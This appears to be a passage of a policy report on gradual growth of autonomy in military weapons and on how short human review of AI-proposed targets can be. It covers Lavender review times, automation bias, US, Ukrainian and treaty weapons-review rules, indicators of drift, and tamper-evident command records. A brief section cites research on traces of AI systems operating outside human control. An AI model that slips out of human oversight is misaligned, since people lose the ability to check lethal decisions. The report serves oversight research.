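| 48 | 60 minutes | about 5 | 80% | about 1 |
| 144 | 20 minutes | about 14 | 60% | about 6 |
| 720 | 4 minutes | 72 | 20% | about 58 |
| 2,880 | 1 minute | 288 | 5% | about 274 |

When the number of proposals rises 15-fold, from 48 to 720, the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve rises 60-fold, because there are more errors to catch and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. The catch rates are guesses, and a real team might do better by quickly passing the obvious cases and studying the rest. But it would have to know which cases were obvious, and it might be relying on the software for that too.

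A commander who notices the problem can add reviewers, but to keep an hour for each of 720 proposals, the headquarters would need 90 people instead of six. Requiring two people to check every target would halve the time each reviewer has per target unless the headquarters also doubled its staff.

The formula gives the time reviewers could spend, which may be more than they do spend. With Lavender, checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, or a month's work for 26 people working eight hours every day, which is a small team for a large military at war. An officer who approved 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each would spend only 20 minutes a day on them. If 20 seconds was typical, a shortage of reviewers can't fully explain the short reviews. Reviewers may have had other duties, or superiors who saw little point in longer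 checks. The officer who gave the 20-second figure also said the method "saved a lot of time".

### The strikes on Iran

The same calculation shows that strike totals from the 2026 war with Iran fit both fairly careful review and very hasty review, so anyone studying the approvals can learn little from them. The United States and Israel claimed 4,000 strikes in four days, or 1,000 a day. Fourteen people working 12-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each strike. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve a day's strikes in under six hours.

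The total also combines strikes by two militaries, which may have approved targets differently, and it leaves out the proposals that reviewers rejected, which may number in the thousands. If planners had spread 4,000 reviews over 100 days before the war, they would have handled only 40 a day. They would have had much less time to review mobile launchers found during the fighting.

The stated human role is just as uninformative. Even if an operator has always been in the loop for every American strike, as the US defence official claims, we still wouldn't know how long anyone looked at a target, what they saw, or whether AI had proposed the target.

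### Do people trust the machine too much?

Research on automation bias suggests that reviewers often accept a machine's output without enough checking, which makes the time they have for review matter more. Other studies have found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people become more cautious about trusting software as the stakes rise. Because the stakes of approving a strike are so high, it isn't obvious which tendency would be stronger.

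Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a decision aid. The researchers varied whether the aid was human or AI and whether they described it as highly competent or less competent. They registered their design in advance, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

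Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People's responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how the aid's competence was described.

If the same pattern holds among soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make a unit worse at supervising it, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers could assign people to different decision aids but not to different levels of knowledge, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public rather than trained targeting staff, and no lives depended on their answers.

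The effect of describing an aid as competent is more directly relevant, because an army controls what it tells its operators. The US Army told Patriot crews to trust the system. Israeli officers reportedly used a program that their superiors had approved based on a 90% accuracy rate. In both cases, the organisation had decided that the system could be trusted before the reviewer saw any targets.

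Hawley's work on the Patriot suggests that telling operators to be more sceptical would not be enough. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods, and they lose familiarity with tasks that software does for them. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's findings may not transfer exactly to targeting staff who check hundreds of proposals, because they face constant repetition instead of boredom. But Patriot crews and targeting staff both have to spot rare errors in work that a machine usually gets right.

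### When a quick approval is sound

Defenders of fast approval can reply that other people check a strike before the commander approves it. A team may study a weapons depot for weeks, map the nearby houses and estimate the likely civilian harm. The commander may then need only 20 seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. Spending an hour repeating the team's work would add little and might let the target move. The Israeli military's statement describes roughly this process, in which analysts verify targets and commanders weigh the expected harm.

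The reply is right in principle, so a short final review does not prove that nobody decided. But the earlier check has to concern the particular target. The US Army checked its criteria for anti-radiation missiles long before the war, but nobody had checked whether the object over Kuwait was one. The Israeli military reportedly checked a sample of the people Lavender marked, from which a reviewer could learn something about the list but very little about the man he was reviewing. By the officers' account, nobody had to examine the intelligence on that man either.

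Checking only the type of target can be enough when few other things resemble that type and there is no time to check more. Hawley, despite his criticism of the Patriot, supports a high degree of automation against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, because people would be overwhelmed. The Patriot batteries' nine engagements of real ballistic missiles in 2003 support his view. But the batteries also shot down an F/A-18 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile, so false alarms can occur even with this type of target.

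An earlier check also has to be recent enough, and the person who approves the attack has to see its results. A commander who sees only the word "verified" can't tell whether an analyst spent three hours or 20 seconds on the target.

Useful records would show who opened the underlying intelligence on each target, for how long, and when the latest piece of it arrived. A log of final approvals is less useful because careful and careless processes can produce the same log. The fuller records would support the military's account if analysts spent an hour on each target before a 20-second approval, and the officers' account if those 20 seconds were the only human attention a target received.

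Records of how often people reject proposals would also help show whether they are still deciding. If 10% of proposals are wrong and people reject only 1% across all stages, they can have caught at most a tenth of the errors. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret when nobody knows the error rate, because the software may make very few errors. An armed force could test whether reviewers catch errors by adding proposals it knows are wrong to their queue, with a separate block to keep those proposals from reaching a weapon. Reviewers who reject 95 out of 100 of these planted proposals are still deciding, however quickly they work. The test has to take place on a busy day and be unannounced, because reviewers who know about it will slow down.

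## Do weapons reviews and policies catch small changes?

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target instead of an hour still complies with a rule that a person must approve every strike. Other rules require more, but most apply only after a particular event, such as the purchase of a new weapon. Autonomy can grow step by step without triggering these rules if no step counts as such an event.

A test case makes the rules easier to compare. An army already uses a drone with terminal guidance, and the maker sends an update like version 4 of the invented FPV drone. After the update, if the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, the drone searches an area the pilot drew before launch and attacks an armoured vehicle it finds there.

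### When does the Pentagon require senior approval?

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department replaced that version in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update, which was due by 3 September, so details of the 2023 version may be out of date, although Small Wars Journal still described it as the governing text in mid-August.

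On its face, the 2023 version covers the test case. The Department of Defense requires senior approval for autonomous weapons that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system", so a drone isn't exempt from review because it is already in service.

Several groups of weapons don't need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
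- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects.

The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand. A manually flown FPV drone may well count as a hand-guided munition, in which case the directive wouldn't cover it until someone added terminal guidance.

If the army installs the search mode but tells pilots not to use it, it is less clear whether the updated drone needs approval. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do and semi-autonomous ones by what they are "intended" to do, so the drone now fits both definitions. One paragraph of the directive requires approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but the flow chart exempts weapons that the department intends to use only in semi-autonomous mode. This ambiguity matters for some existing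 weapons, such as the Altius, that are reportedly semi-autonomous only because of their users' policy.

The text is clearer about turning the mode on later. The commanders who run US operations must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without senior approval. Turning on a mode that takes the weapon outside its exemption therefore needs approval even if the software stays the same. But the commander can enforce this only after learning of the change, which may be hard when a unit can change a setting on a cheap drone by itself.

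The army could also argue that the updated drone is still semi-autonomous because it resembles a homing missile. The Department of Defense classes missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only targets the operator has selected. The comparison is fairly good if a pilot spots three tanks in a field and sends the drone to search that field. It's much worse if the pilot draws a box of 20 square kilometres and hopes that any armoured vehicle inside is hostile. The directive sets no maximum search area or time, so a unit could widen the box a little at a time without reaching a point where the drone clearly stops being semi-autonomous.

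The 2012 version barred weapons from selecting new targets after losing communications. That was the limit most relevant to the test case of a drone that loses its link, but the 2023 version doesn't contain it. Officials may have thought it redundant, since a weapon that picks new targets is autonomous and needs approval anyway. But engineers can apply a plain design rule more easily than a test based on how somebody intends to use the weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits and turned a vague process into a clear procedure.

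### Who checks whether a review is necessary?

Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs senior review. A Pentagon working group can advise on this, but only when a service or agency asks. The department also wants officials to document the reasons for an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. A later update may not go through either stage. Formal development begins at a set milestone in a major purchasing programme, or after a preliminary design review in a smaller one, and an update from a small firm may not involve either.

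Outsiders can't tell how often the review catches a modification. When asked at a January 2023 briefing for civil society whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process, a department official said he couldn't comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, now requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notices should make deliberate exceptions easier to find, but they won't reveal gradual growth in autonomy, because officials ask for a waiver only after recognising that a weapon needs a review.

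The rules work better for autonomous weapons that have already passed senior review. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that the senior officials approved. Officials compare each new version with the approved one instead of the previous one, so several small changes can add up to a substantial difference. This avoids the mistake of the ministry that approved five upgrades one at a time. But the rules don't set a numerical threshold for "substantially". The drone in the test case has also never had a senior review, so there is no approved version to compare it with. Its earlier updates only had to keep it semi-autonomous.

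### Testing covers more changes

US testing rules apply to far more updates than senior review does. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any change requires appropriate testing, and testers must identify new operating states, which would include a search mode. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. Heavier jamming could be one, even if the software hasn't changed.

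Testers look for damage to safety features and attacks on unintended targets. A drone that reliably finds and destroys enemy tanks could pass, even though its pilot no longer chooses them. The Pentagon's operational testing office directs much of this work. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

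The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft in June 2026 that would write the existing review process into law. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require weapons to record how they select targets. The draft would probably preserve the ambiguities of the current review, but the weapons' records could show investigators whether a pilot or the software chose a target, if those records survive the attack.

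Another rule in the White House memorandum could catch the update. Agencies must ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a maker could no longer add a search mode unannounced. However, the surrounding text is mostly about preventing companies from disabling or withholding their products, and an official could approve the update thinking it only improves performance under jamming. The rule also doesn't cover changes that military units make themselves.

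### Is a modified drone a new weapon?

Many other countries rely on weapons reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state bound by the Protocol must determine whether international law would prohibit using a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Britain, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not.

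The treaty doesn't define "new". In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states also review an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function. The test case fits this description well, because a drone that used to follow marked targets now selects them. Other steps are less clear. For example, a ministry could describe a longer lock-on distance as the same function working better, even though it lengthens the time when nobody can stop the attack. The guide is advice, and each state decides how to follow it.

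Turning on a mode the drone already has might count as a new "method of warfare", since the phrase refers to how armed forces use weapons. It's harder to argue that giving each pilot four drones instead of one is a new method.

US policy is more explicit about modifications than Article 36. The Department of Defense requires legal reviews of the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and doesn't limit this to modifications that alter a weapon's function. The updated drone should therefore get a legal review even if officials decide it doesn't need senior approval.

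A legal review may still miss gradual increases in autonomy. Lawyers decide whether armed forces can use the weapon lawfully, and they might approve a drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert, perhaps with limits on where it may fly. They don't have to determine how much the pilot's role has shrunk since the army bought the drone. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't find out whether one took place.

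Software that keeps learning during use would pose a further problem, because it could change without any update for lawyers to examine. Lundgren and Wood argue that such weapons almost certainly couldn't go through the testing that permissible use requires.

### What exactly does Ukraine ban?

The answer to the test case depends on which public description of Ukraine's ban is used. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, this would outlaw terminal guidance, which the defence ministry openly promotes, so it can't accurately describe the policy in force.

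In UNITED24 Media's version of the rule, a person must verify the target in the final stage. This version is more plausible because it lets software steer the drone. The updated drone would break this rule whenever it attacked a vehicle nobody had marked.

If the ban covers only attacks against people, as Tom's Hardware describes it, crews might be allowed to let the drone search for armoured vehicles, even though most of those vehicles have people inside. The ministry's looser wording from September 2026, that a person decides "on use", could allow even more.

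Small Wars Journal cites no law or order for the ban. The requirement to verify targets fits most of the evidence, but outsiders can't tell how strictly the ministry applies it. It also seems to restrict what crews do rather than what software a drone carries, so an update could legally install the search mode. If the ban already applied in 2024, the reported "Terminator mode" test was either an exception or a violation.

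If the reported talks with defence companies lead the government to loosen the ban, and it publishes that decision, the change would be open policy rather than creep. Outsiders could then check later practice against the published text.

Drones also need official admission (codification) before the armed forces can use them as standard equipment. The government simplified this on 25 November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів* (2026). Drone makers can now apply without waiting for the military to establish a need for their model. The government went further for electronic warfare equipment, which it will admit within ten days of successful trials, with the manufacturer responsible for the accuracy of the data.

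Codification applies to new models, and the announcement doesn't mention autonomy or software updates. The test drone could probably keep its existing admission unless the ministry treated the update as creating a new model. The easier procedure removes one occasion for an official to ask what a drone's new function is for. But it may also encourage makers to submit a modified drone as a new model instead of updating the old one, which would make the modification easier to see.

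### Britain and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 air power doctrine, which Lundgren and Wood quote, states that the country has no armed autonomous aircraft and "no intention of developing them". If an update turned a British drone into such an aircraft, this statement would become false, but it wouldn't require anyone to re-examine the drone. Britain's obligations under Article 36 are therefore more useful in the test case than its doctrine.

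Press reports in 2026 suggested that Britain may drop a requirement that people choose targets. Such reports are much weaker evidence than a published policy. Officials would also have to decide on the change, so it wouldn't be creep if the government announced it.

International rules are at an early stage. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

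According to Lundgren and Wood, the UN expert group's 2026 definition of lethal autonomous weapons covers weapons "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention "in a way that results in loss of life". It does not distinguish between new and modified weapons. The drone in the test case would seem to meet the definition as soon as the search mode worked, even if the army kept the mode switched off.

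Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill someone. States may also object, because a test based on capability could include many weapons they now describe as semi-autonomous. A definition doesn't oblige anyone to check whether an old weapon now meets it, so the experts would have to add a duty to re-examine modified weapons.

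### The test case and two smaller changes

The table shows how the rules apply to the update and to two changes that don't alter the software. It uses UNITED24 Media's version of the Ukrainian ban.

| Rule | Update adds a search mode | Unit turns on a search mode it already had | Each pilot gets four drones instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Applies if the army means to use the mode, open if it doesn't | Applies | Does not apply |
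| US testing | Applies | Open | Open |
| US legal review | Applies | Open | Probably does not apply |
| Article 36 review | Probably applies | Open | Probably does not apply |
| Ukraine's ban | Applies once crews use the mode | Applies | Does not apply if the pilot still verifies each target |
| Ukraine's codification | Open | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| UN definition of 2026 | Drone now meets it | Drone already met it | No effect |

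Most of the rules can catch the update if somebody describes it accurately. They are less likely to catch it if the maker calls it a fix for lost links, even though that would be true. The rules are weakest at catching reductions in human supervision. The US directive requires commanders to use weapons consistently with how they were tested and how operators were trained, so assigning four drones to each pilot would violate it if the testers had assumed one drone per pilot. If the testers hadn't specified a number, the directive gives commanders little guidance.

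Requiring a "human in the loop" wouldn't solve this. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase sets no threshold for how much the person must do, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Likewise, the pilot in the test case is in the loop if the task includes drawing the search area, but out of it if the task is selecting a vehicle.

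DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to judge its use of AI in targeting by meaningful human control instead, and to establish that control at several stages of development and use. This standard is better for judging supervision, but someone still has to reapply it when the number of drones per pilot rises.

### The case for flexible rules

Defenders of flexible rules argue that no single amount of human control suits every weapon. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague for this reason. A ship's crew facing a missile over open sea needs different rules from a drone pilot searching for vehicles near a village. A fixed minimum of, say, 30 seconds of human review per target could prevent the crew from defending the ship and still be too short for the drone pilot.

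Reviewing every update could also take too long. Suppose a drone gets an update every two weeks and each review takes three months. By the end of the first review, six more updates would be waiting and the enemy might have changed its jamming again. Some delayed updates would also make the drone safer. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the Department of Defense requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, but a slow review of every correction would keep weapons with known faults in service.

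A Hoover Institution essay offers a third reason not to focus on the moment of attack. It argues that people have the most control over an autonomous weapon early on, when they decide its purpose and design, and that states should look for human control and responsibility over the weapon's whole life. On this view, a weapon could have been under human control even if no pilot was present when it attacked.

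These are good arguments against setting the same amount of control for every weapon, but weaker ones against fixing when a weapon must be checked again. An army could leave the required level of judgment flexible and still insist on a short check whenever an update, a setting or a staffing change affects who selects the target or who can stop the attack. Most corrections would pass quickly because they affect neither. The Hoover Institution's argument supports such a check, because an update that adds a search mode reopens a design decision that people made before the weapon entered service.

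Deciding what should trigger a review would still be difficult. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to targeting or decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. The paper argues for judging weapons by their behaviour because a loitering munition that switches between human-approved and AI-executed attacks can escape a rule that covers only "fully autonomous" weapons.

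Their proposal would probably cover the test drone even before the update, if its terminal guidance relied on machine learning. It would also cover software that only recommends targets, which the Pentagon's directive excludes unless officials count it as part of a weapon system. But the drone would already be in the regulated category when the search mode arrived, so the update wouldn't trigger anything new. To address changes within the category, regulators would need a second test in which they compare the drone with the version they last examined.

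## Which indicators would reveal the drift early?

Nobody has a validated set of indicators that regulators could use to tell whether a drone has become more autonomous since they last examined it. Validating a set would mean testing it on weapons with known histories and finding that it detects real growth in autonomy without too many false alarms. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that most frameworks for autonomous weapons and AI safety lack concrete metrics. According to Hepworth and colleagues, there isn't even an accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

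Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing these indicators in *Signals in the Noise*, which lists 12 traces that AI systems operating outside human control might leave in open sources. They interviewed 14 experts and wrote mostly about civilian AI. They call their framework exploratory because no confirmed loss of control exists to test it on. One finding applies directly to weapons. As AI agents prove useful, people check their output less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Observers therefore have to watch how people respond to the machine as well as what the machine does.

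The table lists ten indicators, none of which has a record of catching drift. "Published" means that a named work proposes the measure or explains why it matters. "Assembled" means that this report builds the indicator from cases such as the Patriot and the V2U. "The change" is the moment when units in combat start leaving more to the software.

| Indicator | Origin | Data source | Who can see it | Moves before or after the change | How it misleads |
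|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the last human input to impact | Published | Drone and console logs, trial results | Units and makers; outsiders only roughly | Possible time before, actual time with it | The pilot may still be able to abort after the last input |
| What the person specifies: an object, a class or an area | Published | Orders, manuals, footage of screens | Units; outsiders at demonstrations | With it | An "area" may be one field or a whole district |
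| Search area and duration | Published | Mission plans; brochures for the maximum | Units; outsiders see the maximum | Maximum before, actual figures with it | A large area of sea may be safer than a few streets |
| Share of attacks completed after link loss | Assembled | Flight logs | Units, and ministries that pool the logs | With it | It includes targets that a pilot had already marked |
| Drones per operator | Published | Staffing plans, tenders, rosters | Units; outsiders see some plans | Planned ratio before, actual ratio with it | An average hides moments when several drones need the pilot at once |
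| Time per approval and share of proposals rejected | Partly published | Logs of decision-support systems, testimony | Headquarters; outsiders through leaks | After | Others may have checked the target earlier; good software also leads to few rejections |
| Breadth of target profiles | Published | Brochures, code from wrecks | Makers and investigators | Before | Software may label an object without being allowed to attack it |
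| Processors and missing antennas in wreckage | Assembled | Recovered weapons | Whoever holds the wreck, usually the enemy | Fitted before, found after | The processor may be there for navigation |
| Procurement wording | Published | Tenders, contracts, budgets | Anyone, if the buyer publishes them | Before | Sellers exaggerate, buyers write vaguely, and projects fail |
| Operator training: hours, and the share spent on questioning the software | Assembled | Course plans, budgets | Armed forces; outsiders in part | Either | Better simulators may teach more in fewer hours |

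*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that a person's control over a projectile depends on the time between the decision and the outcome, and on what could go wrong in between, which is a reason to time the last part of an attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into military systems, would authorise a mission only for a fixed area, period and class of targets, so all three are worth recording. Hepworth and colleagues name a rising ratio of robots to humans as a concern but give no figures for it. A report that SIPRI (2020) prepared with the Red Cross organises human control by who exercises it, when, and how to determine its type and degree. These categories can serve as headings for collecting such measures, but the report does not provide a scale.

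The table deliberately omits the number of human approvals. As *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) puts it, an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, if any. An army could therefore record a human approval for every strike even if its operators were approving them by reflex.

Outsiders can see some early indicators, but these mostly concern what a weapon can do or what an army plans. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to collect but only moderately useful for detecting institutional drift. Units and headquarters hold the logs that measure actual use, so outsiders can get an early warning that creep is possible but will rarely see it happening.

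### An invented example: marking the target from farther away

Suppose the pilot of a drone flying at 20 metres per second marks a parked lorry and then gives no further input. The table shows how long the drone flies without input, and how far someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could get in that time. The last column gives the size of the circle around the lorry from which a pedestrian could reach it before the drone does.

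| Distance at which the pilot marks the lorry | Time without human input | Distance a pedestrian can walk | Area from which someone could reach the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 15 seconds | about 23 metres | about 1,600 square metres |
| 1 kilometre | 50 seconds | 75 metres | about 17,700 square metres |
| 3 kilometres | 150 seconds | 225 metres | about 159,000 square metres |

The time grows tenfold from the first row to the last, but the area grows a hundredfold. A pilot who marks the lorry from 300 metres can see nearly everyone who could be next to it at impact. From 3 kilometres, the pilot would have to consider people two streets away, whom the camera may not show.

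An operator may still be able to stop an attack after giving the last input. If a pilot marks the lorry from 3 kilometres away and the link holds until the drone is 300 metres from it, the pilot can call off the attack for the first 135 seconds of the 150-second flight. Nobody can intervene during the flight if the link fails immediately after the marking. A useful log would therefore record both the last human input and the last moment when someone could have stopped the attack.

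The definition also has to exclude input unrelated to the target. In version 4 of the invented FPV drone, the software picks a vehicle if the link fails before the pilot has marked one. If any movement of the control stick counts, the clock starts when the link fails and may show 20 seconds. If only input about the target counts, the clock starts when the pilot draws the search area before launch, perhaps 15 minutes earlier. The longer figure is right because nobody has judged any particular vehicle since then.

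### A threshold that doesn't move

Suppose the same army updates its drone regularly, and each update lets the pilot mark targets from 25% farther away. Officials measure the change accurately and investigate any update that adds 30% or more to the time the drone operates without human input. Before the first update, a second office committed to re-examining the drone once that time passes 45 seconds, three times the original. These numbers are invented.

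| Update | Marking distance | Time without human input | Increase over the previous version | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 m | 15 s | – | – | – |
| 1 | 375 m | 19 s | 25% | No alarm | No alarm |
| 2 | 469 m | 23 s | 25% | No alarm | No alarm |
| 3 | 586 m | 29 s | 25% | No alarm | No alarm |
| 4 | 732 m | 37 s | 25% | No alarm | No alarm |
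| 5 | 916 m | 46 s | 25% | No alarm | Alarm |
| 10 | 2,794 m | 140 s | 25% | No alarm | Alarm, unless the review reset the limit |

The officials would never investigate, however many updates the maker sent. In the earlier example of five upgrades, the ministry miscalculated the risk of each step. Here every measurement is correct, but the officials still miss the growth in autonomy because the baseline changes with each update.

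A fixed limit is meant to make somebody review the whole change, and the reviewer may well decide that the drone is acceptable. It does not imply that 46 seconds is dangerous and 44 is safe. A maker could stop at 44 seconds to avoid the review, but that would be a success of a kind, since the limit would have capped the growth.

The greater danger is that officials raise the limit every time a drone reaches it. NASA's standard for acceptable O-ring damage loosened similarly. An army could require a named official to record each new limit alongside the original, so that any further increase would at least be deliberate.

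### Which baseline?

Any limit on the growth of autonomy needs a baseline. The ICRC's *EXPERT MEETING* (2021), on a conference held in March 2016, notes the "incremental increase" of autonomy in the critical functions and recommends using existing weapons to learn where the limits belong. Existing weapons are the only ones with a record to learn from, but the most autonomous one in service would make a poor baseline. The Harpy can circle for nine hours and then attack a radar nobody has looked at, so if it were the baseline, no FPV drone would ever trigger a warning about time without human input.

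It seems better to compare each weapon with the version the army first fielded or last examined in full. A ministry would have to store that version's figures for all ten indicators, including how many drones each pilot handled and how often the link failed. According to Small Wars Journal, military institutions set rules for an asset, buy it and maintain it, but never planned for a software update a week later that greatly expands what it can do. Tying the baseline figures to a software version and a date would partly fix this.

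Indicators that compare a weapon with its own earlier versions would miss a drone that had almost no human control from the start, because there would be no growth in autonomy to detect. They therefore can't replace a judgement about whether the first version was acceptable.

### Could one score replace ten indicators?

A single number would be easier to put in a rule. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for cyber weapons, because they found no existing measure of human control with both a score and a threshold. They score five things from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the weapon, whether it can predict the targets, whether it can override the weapon, how much time it has to intervene, and whether it can audit the decisions afterwards. The total is a weighted sum:

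**control = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit**

The threshold rises with the probability that the target is civilian, reaching 0.875 at 85% and 0.98 at 100%. All 11 documented cyber operations in the study score below 0.875. Volt Typhoon, a long-running intrusion into American infrastructure, comes closest at 0.66, and Stuxnet scores 0.44. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights as illustrative and not fitted to data.

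The formula is a useful checklist, but its total would be a poor warning of creep because gains in one component can hide losses in another. Under its scoring guide, a weapon that people can always stop scores 1 for override, and one that depends on a link that may be unavailable scores 0.5. Losing the permanent link therefore lowers the total by 0.15. An army could offset this by raising its scores for understanding and prediction by 0.3 each, which better documentation might achieve. The total would stay the same even though the pilot could no longer reliably call off an attack. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend checking each component as well as the total.

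The guide also gives a link the same 0.5 whether it fails on 5 flights in 100 or on 50, so heavier jamming would not affect the score. A perfectly controlled attack on a hospital would score 1 and pass the threshold of 0.98, although it would normally be illegal. A measure of creep should include only human control, because the lawfulness of the target is a separate matter.

Another difficulty is how to score an entry when information is missing from public reports. Nayak and colleagues assign the low score and argue that this works against their own conclusion. It seems to favor their conclusion, since low scores make it easier to conclude that no operation was under adequate control. Anyone scoring weapons from open sources will often face this problem, and marking the entry "unknown" is less convenient but more accurate than assigning a low score.

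### Would the indicators have revealed the 2024 test?

The indicators can be tried on a past event, the reported "Terminator mode" test of ten Ukrainian drones. If it took place around mid-2024, the public learned of it about two years later, on 10 June 2026. If it took place during the 2023 counteroffensive, as one account says, the delay was between two and a half and three years.

There were public signs that Ukraine might be capable of such an attack. In October 2022, the officer Yaroslav Honchar spoke vaguely of "fully robotic operations". Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, among deployed military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. But the list also includes Russia's Geran-2, and analysts found no recognition software in early Gerans, so a drone's inclusion is weak evidence that it picks its own targets.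 The clearest sign appeared only in early 2025, when CSIS described a Ukrainian kit that could find and attack targets inside a zone without communications.

Someone following the ten indicators in 2024 could have concluded that an attack like this was becoming possible, but not that it had happened. They would have needed to know what the person specified and whether the drones had a data link, and no public source gave either. Wreckage didn't help, and weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds behind, according to Small Wars Journal. Ten more drones would hardly have stood out on that front either. Lawfare reports that during the battle for Chasiv Yar, drones had hit as many as 90% of the wounded Ukrainian soldiers who reached a stabilisation point. Those were Russian drones, but the figure suggests how common drone attacks had become there.

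The Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia became public much faster, with The New York Times publishing its findings 49 days later. Meduza adds that Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before that attack. Ukrainian investigators could therefore see that an indicator had changed before the deaths, but the public could not. Similarly, Ukrainian intelligence published a list of the V2U's parts about four months after its first known use in combat.

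The likely reason for the difference is that Ukraine held the Russian wrecks and had a motive to publicise them. In the 2024 test, the people with the best evidence had strong reasons to keep quiet, and did so until one of them decided to talk. Outsiders may therefore learn about an army's autonomous weapons mainly from its enemy. If so, autonomy will look more advanced on the side whose opponent discloses more, and it will be hardest to see in armies that aren't at war.

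One event can't validate the indicators, and this one is poorly suited to the purpose because it is unconfirmed and the test was a deliberate step, with no gradual change to detect. Hindsight also makes the earlier signs look more significant than they were. Many companies advertised target recognition in those years, and most of their drones have never been linked to an attack without a human decision. A better case would be a weapon whose army has since opened its records, such as the Patriot. The shift towards automatic mode, the shorter training and the less experienced crews all came before the fatal errors of 2003, although researchers would still have to check how often the same signs appeared in systems that caused no trouble.

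### Proving that a person gave the order

Better records could replace much of the guesswork in detecting this drift. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed keeping records that inspectors could use after an attack to verify that a person had ordered it. They suggested this because a semi-autonomous weapon may be one software switch away from full autonomy. Inspectors can hardly prove that no such switch exists in the code, and states would find the search far too intrusive.

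Their system would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A sealed recorder computes a hash of this record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered even one bit. It stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because its design would be public.
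3. A second glass box on the weapon notes when the weapon fires and receives the code from the console.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes regularly, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the code. The command must have come before the shot.

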